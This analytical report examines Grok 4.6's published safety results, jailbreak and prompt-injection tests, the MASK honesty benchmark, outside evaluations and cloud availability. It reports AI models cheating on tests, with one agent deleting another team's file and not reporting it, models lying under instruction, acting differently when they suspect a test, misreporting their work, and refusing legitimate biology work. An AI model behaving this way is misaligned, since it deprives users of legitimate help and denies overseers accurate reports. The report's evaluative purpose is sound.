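| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Find the main mistake in a lab protocol | 87.0% | 79.6% |

SpaceXAI concludes that the cyber gains were concentrated in defence. The largest gain was in repairing code, but Grok 4.6 also scored about an eighth higher than Grok 4.5 on CVE-Bench, which tests attack. SpaceXAI also gave an unrestricted version of the model to outside evaluators and reports that they confirmed its cyber findings, but it doesn't name them or publish their results.

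On CyberGym, Grok 4.6 scored within four points of GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%) and slightly above Claude Opus 4.8 (78.1%). It is unclear whether it improved on Grok 4.5, because SpaceXAI reported a score of 80.4% for that model in July, which would make Grok 4.6 marginally worse.

On the biology tests, Grok 4.6 improved on practical laboratory questions but lost more than seven points at finding mistakes in protocols, a drop that SpaceXAI doesn't discuss. Its virology score was only 1.9 points higher than Grok 4.5's. But Grok 4.20 scored 54% in April, so if the company ran the test the same way each time, the score rose by 13 points in four months.

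### Which requests it refused

HackerBench is SpaceXAI's own set of hacking exercises, mixed with requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should complete. With its usual safeguards on, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the requests that were harmful or dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 with 22.8%, GPT-5.5 with 25.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%.

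The gap is large, but SpaceXAI decided which requests a model should refuse, and its competitors have different standards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* argues that broad access to cyber abilities makes people safer, because GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol may have completed some of these requests because OpenAI wants it to. SpaceXAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing separate rates for plainly malicious requests and dual-use ones.

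Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless tasks, while GPT-5.5 refused 1.1%. If that 1.1% was a single refusal, there were about 90 harmless tasks. A model that refuses 1% of such tasks would have about a 40% chance of refusing none of the 90.

The next table covers the other tests of refusals and behaviour. Each figure is a failure rate, so lower is better. For the three weapons tests, SpaceXAI reports the share of requests refused, so the table shows the share not refused.

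| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in six languages | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Child safety | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Biological weapons | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long-horizon jailbreaks | not reported | 1.0% |
| Self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
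| MASK-Rectified (dishonesty) | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Sycophancy | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Grok 4.6's perfect scores on biological and chemical weapons are encouraging, but a model that refused every question would also have scored perfectly. Both question sets include harmless questions, and SpaceXAI doesn't report how many of those Grok 4.6 refused.

### Jailbreaks: better on one test, worse on another

A jailbreak is a message designed to make a model give help it would otherwise refuse. Grok 4.6 failed on 0.04% of standard jailbreaks, compared with 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but the two figures may come from different sets of attacks. The set used for the 0.73% figure, published in July, included attacks spread over several turns of conversation. In August, SpaceXAI reported multi-turn attacks separately as long-horizon jailbreaks, on which Grok 4.6 failed 1.0% of the time. If SpaceXAI moved the harder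 attacks into the new category without retesting Grok 4.5, part of the improvement comes from the move.

SpaceXAI also patches the failures it finds, so its models should improve on its own collection of attacks even if they get no better at resisting unfamiliar ones. On StrongREJECT, a public test with a fixed design, Grok 4.6's failure rate more than doubled, to about one attack in 26, and SpaceXAI doesn't explain the increase. I'd give this result more weight than the one from the standard set, though neither is good evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker with plenty of time and a new method.

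### Honesty, self-harm and flattery

MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues designed it to separate honesty from accuracy (*The MASK Benchmark*, 2025). Scale Labs explains that a knowledgeable model may still deceive people when it has a reason to.

Suppose a company instructs a model to promote a heater and to deny that the manufacturer ever recalled it. A customer asks about a recall, and the model denies that there was one. The testers then ask the same model about the recall in a neutral setting. If it consistently answers that the heater was recalled, its denial to the customer was a lie rather than an error caused by a lack of information about the recall.

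SpaceXAI's version, MASK-Rectified, doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That is reasonable for fiction, but the model in the heater example is arguably playing a salesperson, so a lenient grader could excuse its lie. The change in grading probably affects scores a lot. On a version of the original test, xAI measured dishonesty of 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20, while the two latest models scored less than 2% on MASK-Rectified. SpaceXAI hasn't published both scores for any one model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall comes from greater honesty.

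A model fails the self-harm test if it helps someone in crisis hurt themselves, refuses without directing them to support, or doesn't notice that a message implies they are in danger. Grok 4.6 failed in about 0.84% of conversations, compared with 0.5% for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI didn't mention the third kind of failure in July, so if it reused Grok 4.5's score from then, Grok 4.6 may have faced a stricter test.

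Sycophancy here means dropping a correct answer because the user confidently gives a wrong one. Both rates are so low that the difference does not matter in practice.

SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so it's unclear how much of the other declines could be chance. With 1,000 prompts per test and independent results, the increase in the failure rate would be about 3.3 standard errors on StrongREJECT, 2.4 on MASK and only 0.9 on self-harm. With 300 prompts each, none of the increases would reach two standard errors. The first two declines therefore deserve more concern than the third. All three failure rates remain low, but at 0.84%, a service would still mishandle about 8,400 of every million conversations about self-harm.

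### Whether Grok 4.6 falls below the risk thresholds

SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 scores below the safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. The version it cites, which took effect on 30 June, commits the company to releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after reviewing "risk tiers" and adding a safety margin (xAI, 2026). That version gives no score at which a model would move from one tier to another, so outsiders can't check SpaceXAI's claim.

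The previous version did contain numbers. In December, xAI (2025) set two limits for releasing a model:

- It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It had to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK.

Grok 4.6 would probably meet both limits. It answered none of the dangerous biology and chemistry questions in SpaceXAI's August tests, although the limit may be based on different questions. The honesty limit was so lenient that even Grok 4 met it with a dishonesty rate of 43%. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, adds that a model can avoid lying on MASK by being evasive, and that an honest model can still have dangerous goals.

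SpaceXAI's claim is about knowledge, which neither of those limits concerns, and the evidence on knowledge points the other way. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the 22% human baseline in the April card. xAI cautioned in that card that such baselines probably underrate specialists working on their own subject, but a gap this wide is hard to dismiss.

SpaceXAI interprets its results as "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor", meaning little practical help to someone who already has the skills. This doesn't address untrained people, who have more to gain from expert troubleshooting. According to the framework, AI could lower the barrier for people seeking such weapons. SpaceXAI may have good reasons for its conclusion, such as the physical work still being hard, but it hasn't published them.

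OpenAI was more cautious about a comparable model. It treats the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. The two companies define their levels differently, so this doesn't prove SpaceXAI wrong. But OpenAI named the level and applied the corresponding safeguards, while readers can't check the threshold SpaceXAI used.

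### The corrections of 17 August

Five days after the launch, SpaceXAI revised the card and corrected the results of three safety tests (HackerBench, self-harm and MASK) and the legal benchmark. The list of changes omits the old values and the cause of the errors, so readers can't tell whether the corrections made Grok 4.6 look safer or less safe. The legal scores in the launch post match the corrected card, but the post has no scores for the three safety tests.

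Correcting a card is good practice, and SpaceXAI left in two results that make its new model look worse than its old one. Anthropic was more open when it corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It printed both scores on a web-search test (74.72% and 74.01%) and explained that a better detector had found nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended means.

Other figures changed between SpaceXAI's July and August cards without explanation. For example, GPT-5.5's CyberGym score rose from 73.7% to 81.8%. The July card also gives Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 the same pair of scores, 40.7% and 38.4%, on two unrelated tests, which looks like a copying mistake. Small differences between the cards are therefore weak evidence.

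### What SpaceXAI did not report

The published results are narrower than April's in several areas, although SpaceXAI called its safety testing its "widest-ever suite" at launch. The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 include none of the following tests of Grok 4.20.

| What xAI tested in April | Result for Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|
| Carrying out malicious tasks as an agent | 30% of tasks |
| Obeying hostile instructions planted in material it reads | 33% of attacks succeeded |
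| Acting against its user in scenarios built to provoke it | 14% |
| Acting against xAI in such scenarios | 4% |
| Mentioning that it might be in a test | 9% |
| Manipulating another model into saying a chosen word | 8% of games |

The first two omissions matter most for Grok 4.6. In April, Grok 4.20 refused almost every harmful request in chat but carried out nearly a third of the malicious tasks it received as an agent. SpaceXAI built its August tests of general refusals around typical consumer chat, even though it was selling Grok 4.6 for agent work and hadn't yet put it in its consumer apps. It says the results also apply to Grok Build but publishes no separate figures for it.

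An agent also reads web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote, which could contain instructions its user never gave. One in three of these attacks succeeded in the earlier test, a poor result, and a company considering Grok 4.6 for its inbox would want to know whether that had improved. SpaceXAI may have repeated the test, since its framework promises continual work on the problem, but it hasn't published a new result.

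A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does elsewhere, so awareness of being tested affects how far to trust all the other results. Grok 4.6 sometimes takes graders into account. In one of LatchBio's biology runs, it chose an answer because it believed that answer was the expected one. The April figure counted only cases in which the model stated its suspicion that it was being tested, so the true rate may have been higher.

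The August card also has no measure of cheating, such as deleting a failing test. SpaceXAI chose some coding benchmarks that are designed to resist cheating, which helps keep it from inflating the scores but doesn't measure how often the model tried to cheat.

SpaceXAI dropped another useful test, FalseClaimBench, from its safety tests between July and August. It compares an agent's account of its work with the files it leaves behind. Grok 4.5's accounts were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. After Grok 4.6's release, users complained of misleading summaries, and LatchBio found that the model had invented a cell count. A new score would have shown whether these were rare errors or whether Grok 4.6 describes its work less truthfully than Grok 4.5.

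The framework lists four kinds of severe risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The August card includes no test of manipulation and little on loss of control beyond the honesty and sycophancy scores. xAI promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to publish detailed cards that cover each model's limitations, and this card falls short of that standard.

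AI that speeds up AI research isn't among the four risks either. OpenAI assesses "AI Self-Improvement" as a danger and found that GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below its High threshold. SpaceXAI measures similar abilities but presents them as a benefit, because a model that helps train its successor speeds up progress.

OpenAI reports that it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, or about 80 such chips running for a year, to look for jailbreaks that work on many requests. SpaceXAI doesn't give a comparable figure. It also reports safety results only at high effort, although customers can choose xhigh. The longer reasoning at xhigh could make the model more careful or more capable of harm.

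### The case against refusing too much

SpaceXAI argues that refusing legitimate work is dangerous. If a model won't discuss pathogens, it can't help a hospital identify an outbreak or a researcher develop a treatment. In September the company called this risk and the risk of helping someone with malicious aims "equally serious".

The argument is good for everyday work. If a service receives a million legitimate biology requests for every one from a person planning an attack, refusing 1% of the legitimate requests would obstruct up to 10,000 people. The argument is also strong in cybersecurity, where defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. It is much weaker for the few requests that could help cause mass deaths, because the harm from one mistake could outweigh the inconvenience to a very large number of researchers.

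SpaceXAI seems to accept this in practice. On BioUseBench, its internal set of biology questions, Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most sensitive dual-use requests, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI describes these requests as non-malicious, so by its own account the model refuses people with legitimate questions to keep the answers from people who might misuse them.

The company also promises never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". Its tables list Claude Fable 5's scores as "with fallback", meaning another model may have handled some requests. A user unaware of such a switch may blame the wrong model for a poor answer, and a researcher may publish results from a model they didn't mean to test. Under SpaceXAI's promise, a customer should get either Grok 4.6 or a visible refusal.

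The promise doesn't stop SpaceXAI from changing Grok 4.6 itself. The safety results in the August card describe the model at launch, not the newer checkpoint that LatchBio reported on in September.

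## Safety tests by outside groups

The most detailed outside safety test of Grok 4.6 is LatchBio's BioSecBench-Refusal, for which experts disguised dangerous biology requests as ordinary research. The version of Grok 4.6 available around 1 September 2026 refused 59.2% of these requests and completed 64.8% of the legitimate tasks. No other model LatchBio had tested exceeded 50% on both.

Few other outside safety tests of Grok 4.6 are public. A widely reported December finding that a Grok model cheated in 50.9% of test runs is about Grok 4.7.

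### Routine research beside concealed hazards

In SpaceXAI's own tests, Grok 4.6 refused every openly dangerous request about biological weapons, but people who want such help may disguise their requests. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 107 tasks, written by 14 experts, that account for this. Sixty-one are legitimate analyses adapted from published research. The other 46 are fictional scenarios that look like real research but conceal a hazard, for instance in the attached data.

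A model that reacts only to alarming words will do badly on both sets. It will flag many of the routine tasks, which are full of words like "pathogen", and miss most of the concealed hazards, which rarely contain such words.

LatchBio's first results, for 16 combinations of model and harness, showed this problem. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazards, and nearly every combination refused a larger share of routine tasks than of hazards. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91, so models that refused more hazards also tended to refuse more routine tasks.

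### How the score combines the two rates

SpaceXAI describes the overall score as a "trial-weighted harmonic mean" of the refusal rate *R* and the completion rate *C*. The ordinary harmonic mean is 2*RC*/(*R* + *C*), which for Grok 4.6 is 2 × 0.592 × 0.648/(0.592 + 0.648), or 61.9%. SpaceXAI reports an average of 62.1% across harnesses, and the weighting probably explains the difference.

The table compares the harmonic mean with a simple average. All the rows except Grok 4.6's are invented.

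| Behaviour | Hazards refused | Routine tasks completed | Simple average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Completes everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Refuses nearly everything | 90% | 20% | 55% | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.2% | 64.8% | 62% | 62% |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a model can't make up for failing one half of the test by doing well on the other. The score of the model in the third row would rise by less than one point if it refused all the hazards instead of 90%, but by 12 points if it completed 30% of the routine tasks instead of 20%.

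LatchBio describes the score differently, as a "weighted sum", which would be much more lenient. If the weights were proportional to the number of tasks, a model that complied with every request would score 57%, five points below Grok 4.6. Grok 4.6 scores about 62% under either rule because its two rates are similar, but its lead over more permissive models depends heavily on which rule LatchBio used.

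### Rivals' rates and the hazards Grok 4.6 missed

Neither company's post gives the rates for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The first results, which are for older models, give some idea of how competing models perform. Claude Opus models refused the most hazards and also the most routine tasks. If a single Opus configuration had both of the highest refusal rates, it would have refused 62% of the hazards and completed at most 26% of the routine tasks, and the harmonic mean of those two rates would be at most 37%.

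Grok 4.6 did about as well on hazards as the strictest earlier configuration, with the advantage that it also did most of the legitimate work.

Grok 4.6's score of 59.2% is equivalent to missing about 19 of the 46 hazards. The scenarios were fictional, and a model that accepts a task may still do it badly, so Grok 4.6 didn't necessarily produce 19 usable answers. But a real attacker can rephrase a request and try again. If attempts were independent and each had a 40.8% chance of getting past the model, three attempts would give a 79% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and SpaceXAI's monitoring might notice the pattern, but the model's refusals alone aren't enough protection.

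The 35% of routine tasks that the model did not complete also matter to researchers. SpaceXAI calls the completion rate "routine compliance", which suggests that most of the 35% were refusals, but neither post separates refusals from failed attempts. LatchBio's *We can detect new pathogens in days*, about a related benchmark, recommends reporting capability and refusal separately.

Both rates are also uncertain because the samples are small. If each task is scored as pass or fail, the standard error is about seven percentage points for the hazards and six for the routine tasks. Grok 4.6 could have refused fewer than half of a different set of 46 hazards.

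### Refusals from reasoning instead of filters

Nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, whichever harness LatchBio used. For most of the models in the first results, the provider's filter caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model could consider them, and the model refused 4% after reasoning.

Grok 4.6 declined one task after opening the attached file and finding that it conflicted with the harmless cover story. It helped with tasks aimed at neutralising a toxin but refused those aimed at redesigning one.

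The first results gave only modest support for relying on reasoning. When LatchBio asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and an earlier Grok refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazards, up from 13%. That is at most about three more tasks out of 46. Grok 4.6's refusal rate of 59.2% is a far bigger improvement.

A safeguard that depends on reasoning may weaken when the model reasons less. At low effort, Grok 4.6 might not examine the files closely enough to notice a problem. LatchBio generally ran the agents at their highest effort, which is xhigh for Grok 4.6, and neither post gives refusal rates by effort. LatchBio may also have tested the model on a service without SpaceXAI's filters, so the results are weak evidence of how good those filters are.

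Recognising a concealed hazard is also useful for public health. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues) contains 100 tasks in which an agent has to work out the right analysis from raw sequencing data, for example to classify organisms or detect genetic engineering. Grok 4.6 succeeded on 53.5%, behind Claude Opus 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about five points. Because the model failed on nearly half the tasks, a person still has to check its analysis.

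### A newer checkpoint under the same name

LatchBio calls the September result "a significant improvement from the earlier-tested versions of Grok 4.6" but doesn't give those versions' scores, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. The 13% for an earlier Grok can't serve as a baseline because that was a different model.

It is also unclear whether customers ever used the weaker versions. LatchBio refers to the "currently-served version", which implies that SpaceXAI had replaced the launch version. But LatchBio published its first study of Grok 4.6 the day after release, so some of its early tests may have used a pre-release checkpoint. In its post, SpaceXAI compares the new results with those of Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.3 and doesn't mention a change to Grok 4.6.

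SpaceXAI's model card, last revised on 17 August, attributes its results to the "final deployed checkpoint" but doesn't identify that checkpoint by date or number. If SpaceXAI has since replaced it, the card describes a model that customers can no longer use, and nobody outside the company can tell which scores still apply to the current model. SpaceXAI could solve this by giving each checkpoint an identifier and rerunning the main safety tests whenever it changes the weights.

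The change LatchBio reported was good for buyers, but an unannounced update could just as easily make a model worse at something they rely on. A laboratory that approved Grok 4.6 in August after its own trials can't assume that the approval still applies. It could keep a few dozen of its own tasks, rerun them every week and investigate any sudden change in the results. This is especially important when most refusals come from the model itself and not a separate filter, because any retraining can change which requests the model refuses but would leave a filter unchanged.

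Researchers face a similar problem when they try to replicate results. If one group had measured a 30% refusal rate in August and another had measured 59% in September, the second would seem to have failed to replicate the first, even if both had measured correctly. Papers on Grok 4.6 should therefore give the dates of their runs and publish the transcripts. Even then, nobody could repeat the August experiment unless SpaceXAI kept the old checkpoint available.

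### How independent LatchBio's test was

SpaceXAI calls LatchBio's analysis "independent". Neither company says in its post who paid for it, and no commercial tie between the two appears to be public. LatchBio isn't among the 14 evaluation partners SpaceXAI thanks in the model card. The companies published their posts on the same day, so they must have coordinated, but that is common and doesn't imply payment.

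LatchBio built the benchmark with partners at American Wetware. One of those partners, Patrick Boyle, described his daily experience of using AI models for bioengineering as "one of frustration", because the models refused legitimate work. SpaceXAI shares that concern. Other experts might reasonably give more weight to the hazards, though this doesn't make the benchmark unfair.

LatchBio tested the newer checkpoint less than three weeks after the launch. If SpaceXAI had seen the earlier scores, it could have trained the model on similar tasks, and the improvement might not extend to hazards disguised in other ways. There is no direct evidence that it did so. Testing the model on a new set of concealed hazards, written after September, would help show whether the improvement extends beyond the original tasks.

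### Gray Swan's cheating rate for Grok 4.7

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security and safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December. The tracker includes a benchmark for reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

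The shortcuts include tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of program files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
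| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so 50.9% could mean that Grok 4.7 cheated about half the time in every scenario, or almost always in half of them. In the second case, the standard error would be about ten points and the 95% range roughly 30% to 70%. Even 30% is far above the leading models' rates. Grok 4.7 probably cheats much less often in everyday work, because the scenarios presumably all offer a chance to cheat.

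News reports on the tracker give a cheating rate for Grok 4.7 but not for Grok 4.6. Rates can differ a lot between neighbouring versions of a model. Claude Opus 5, for example, cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7's larger base model and longer reinforcement learning run could have made cheating more or less common. A figure for Grok 4.6 would have to come from its own report among the tracker's 78 model reports. The Grok 4.7 result is still a good reason to test Grok 4.6 for cheating before trusting it with unsupervised work.

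Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so that developers can't train on them.

### Jailbreak tests and government institutes

The research nonprofit FAR.AI reported the most worrying outside result for a close relative of Grok 4.6. It tested Grok 4.5 and other models for "universal" jailbreaks, which are reusable attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to spend $58 to find one that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

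This is consistent with Grok 4.5's failure rate of under 1% on SpaceXAI's standard jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one method that works reliably. FAR.AI's July results came too early to include Grok 4.6. That model's failure rate on the standard jailbreaks is even lower, but this doesn't guarantee that it would withstand a search like FAR.AI's.

Scale AI ran the test on radiological and nuclear weapons, the only safety test in the model card with a named outside evaluator.

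No safety evaluation of Grok 4.6 by METR, the UK's AI Security Institute or its US counterpart appears to be public. The press reported on two British evaluations shortly before Grok 4.6 came out. In July, Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reported that all five models in a test of cyber tasks had cheated and that most wouldn't admit it. On 7 August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described unauthorised actions by agents running on those two companies' models.

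The US government may have tested Grok 4.6 privately. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for evaluating the most advanced models. Without it, outsiders can't tell which models the government examines or what would count as a failure.

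## Cloud availability and the 500,000-token context window

Grok 4.6 went on sale through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft between 19 and 28 August 2026. All three sell the same model, but their terms differ enough to affect its usefulness. Microsoft's version accepts 200,000 tokens at a time, although SpaceXAI advertises 500,000. Google's standard quota makes the full window hard to use, and Amazon runs the model at low effort by default.

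| Service | Date | Status | Context window (tokens) | Where the provider may process requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 19 August | Generally available | 500,000 | Oregon only, the US, or worldwide |
| Google Cloud | 21 August | Generally available | 524,288 | The US or worldwide |
| Microsoft Foundry | 26 August | Public preview | 200,000 | Worldwide |
| Bedrock in AWS GovCloud | 28 August | Available | 500,000 | Two US government regions |

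The Bedrock and Foundry dates come from SpaceXAI's announcements, *Grok 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock* (xAI, 2026) and *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (xAI, 2026). Amazon's model card lists the Bedrock launch as a day earlier. GovCloud, which AWS added last (AWS, 2026), is a separate part of Amazon's cloud for US government agencies and their contractors.

### What a business gains by buying through a cloud provider

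SpaceXAI sells the model directly at the same base price, so the reasons to use a cloud provider are mostly administrative. For an insurer that already keeps its claims files on AWS, for example, buying from SpaceXAI would mean a new contract, a new security review and a second bill. Through Bedrock, the insurer can use its existing permissions to control which employees and programs may call Grok 4.6, and see the cost alongside its other AWS charges. It can also keep a log of requests and replies, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026).

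The insurer can't read the model's reasoning, however, because Bedrock returns it only in encrypted form. LatchBio found Grok 4.6 claiming in its reasoning that it couldn't see data it had already listed.

Some firms' contracts or regulators restrict where their data can go. On Bedrock, a customer can pay 10% more to keep requests inside the US. In Classmethod's *I Tried Grok 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock Runtime Using the AWS CLI*, the US option covered data centres in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. Bedrock has no equivalent option for Europe. Firms can call Grok 4.6 from Frankfurt or Ireland, but only with worldwide routing, so AWS may process the request on another continent. A firm that has to keep personal data in Europe would need to remove that data from its requests or choose another model.

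Some businesses also want reserved capacity, which means paying in advance for a fixed amount of computing power so that other customers' traffic can't slow their service. AWS doesn't offer this for Grok 4.6. Customers share capacity even on its more expensive Priority tier.

A program that doesn't specify a reasoning effort runs at high on SpaceXAI's API but at low on AWS, so the setting is worth checking when moving a program to Bedrock. The difference lowered Grok 4.6's score on the September version of the Intelligence Index by nine points. A company that overlooks the setting could easily conclude that Bedrock has a worse model.

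### Microsoft Foundry

Foundry is Microsoft's platform for choosing, testing and running AI models. Microsoft's model card lists Grok 4.6 as "Direct from Azure", which means Microsoft manages and supports the model and customers don't need a separate contract with SpaceXAI. Customers can compare it with other models on their own tasks before committing.

Microsoft's launch post, which Argon Systems reposted as *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*, lists one deployment type, Global Standard. Customers pay for the tokens they use, at SpaceXAI's base prices, and Microsoft may process a request in any of its regions. The model card advertises reserved capacity for Direct from Azure models in general, but the launch post gives no reserved-capacity price for Grok 4.6, so the preview may not have included that option.

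SpaceXAI's announcement of the Foundry launch gives a context window of 500,000 tokens, but Microsoft gives 200,000. Microsoft's figure is safer to plan around because Microsoft runs the service. It also set a 200,000-token limit for an earlier model, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Adds Grok 4.3 to Foundry for Enterprise AI Workflows*. SpaceXAI's higher price for long requests starts at 200,000 tokens, so Foundry customers should rarely, if ever, pay it.

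Content filtering on Foundry is less clear. Microsoft turned on its filter, Azure AI Content Safety, by default for Grok 4. It may have done the same for Grok 4.6, but the model card mentions only "built-in safety mechanisms". SpaceXAI runs its own filters for severe harms on only some services and hasn't said which. A business should check which filters are running before it lets the public use the model through Foundry.

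Microsoft recommends Grok 4.6 for coding, research, business analysis and writing reports. It rules out medical, legal, financial and safety-critical decisions without human oversight, as well as work that needs "guaranteed factual accuracy without independent verification". Following that last restriction would mean checking the facts in almost every report the model writes. The launch post praises the model's results on Terminal-Bench 3.0, 3DCodeBench and AA-Briefcase, but those scores come from SpaceXAI, so they add no new evidence.

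Preview status is a serious drawback for work that customers or staff depend on, because Microsoft's uptime guarantees generally exclude previews. A team could reasonably use a preview to test the model or draft internal documents, but a customer service line would need a second model to fall back on.

Grok 4 reached general availability in Microsoft Foundry about five months after it launched there, and Moneypenny's *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (2026) then called it "production-ready". Grok 4.7 came out less than four weeks after Grok 4.6 reached Foundry. At that pace, a model can be out of date long before it reaches general availability.

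### What 500,000 tokens hold

An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so 500,000 tokens are roughly 375,000 words, or 750 single-spaced pages. *War and Peace*, at well over 500,000 words, wouldn't fit. At about ten tokens per line of code, the window holds 50,000 lines, enough for a medium-sized application but far too few for a web browser. The harness's instructions, tool descriptions and the model's output take up some of that space.

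Artificial Analysis (2026) noted at launch that Grok 4.6's 500,000-token window was the same size as Grok 4.5's. But Bedrock had never offered Grok 4.5, according to Classmethod's *I tried xAI's Grok 4.6, which became available on Amazon Bedrock*, so its customers moved straight from Grok 4.3 to a window half the size. Google Cloud customers got a larger window, since Grok 4.3 had a much lower limit there, according to Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3*.

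| Provider | Grok 4.3 window | Grok 4.6 window |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Google | 200,000 | 524,288 |
| Microsoft | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Agents can fill even the larger windows. The record in the discount repair example grows by 2,000 tokens with each step and would reach Microsoft's limit after 95 steps and SpaceXAI's after 245. The median SWE-Marathon run takes 2,347 steps. At the same rate, it would produce more than nine times as much text as the 500,000-token window holds.

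Office work may also exceed the smaller context window. Grok 4.6 read an estimated average of 104,000 tokens per turn on AA-Briefcase. If its context grew steadily from almost nothing, it reached about 208,000 tokens by the end.

Very long jobs therefore depend on compaction, or shortening the older part of the record. SpaceXAI has offered a compaction tool since May, according to its *Release Notes*, and recommends it for long agent runs. In the online shop, a badly shortened record might include the agent's fix to the checkout page but omit that the receipt page still fails.

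### Accepting a long text and using it well

A model can accept 500,000 tokens and still miss important information in them. In the most common test, the model has to find one sentence hidden in a long document. Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, argues that this reveals little about real work, where a model has to reason over many, often ambiguous, passages.

Harder tests produce much lower scores. NoLiMa, from Adobe Research, removes the words that the question and the hidden sentence would normally share. If a story mentions that Marta lives beside the Eiffel Tower, the question might be which character has been to Paris. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, according to a post on DEV Community. The post also compares two older Claude models on a test with eight passages hidden in a million tokens. Claude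 Opus 4.6 scored about 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, although the whole text fit in both models' context windows.

Grok 4.6's most relevant public result is its 81.0% score on AA-LCR. The test's document sets average roughly 100,000 tokens, a fifth of the context window, so the score is encouraging for a long report but is weak evidence of how the model handles a text five times as long. No test of Grok 4.6 near the 500,000-token limit appears to be public.

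SpaceXAI and Cursor both list "managing longer context" among the improvements in Grok 4.7, which suggests they thought Grok 4.6 could do this better. Cursor gives Grok 4.7 a standard window of 256,000 tokens and treats 500,000 as a separate long-context option.

A firm that plans to use the whole window could first test it on contracts it knows well. It could ask questions that each require clauses from two contracts, first with only those two in the window and then with the window nearly full, to see how much, if at all, the extra text reduces accuracy.

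### Google's quota is smaller than the window

Google Cloud limits Grok 4.6 customers to 13 requests, 188,000 input tokens and 16,000 output tokens per minute. A request that filled the 524,288-token context window would need about 2.8 minutes of input quota.

Google doesn't say in its listing what happens to such a request. If Google refuses requests larger than one minute's quota, the usable window is 188,000 tokens, about 36% of the advertised size. If Google accepts the request and makes the customer wait for the quota to recover, the whole window is usable, but only about once every three minutes. Customers should try one oversized request before designing a product around the full window.

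Agents can also reach the quota with much smaller requests. The thirty-step discount repair sends 1.17 million input tokens in total, which would take at least six minutes at this rate. Ten developers sharing the quota would need about an hour to finish one such job each. These estimates assume that Google counts cached input in full, which the listing also does not specify.

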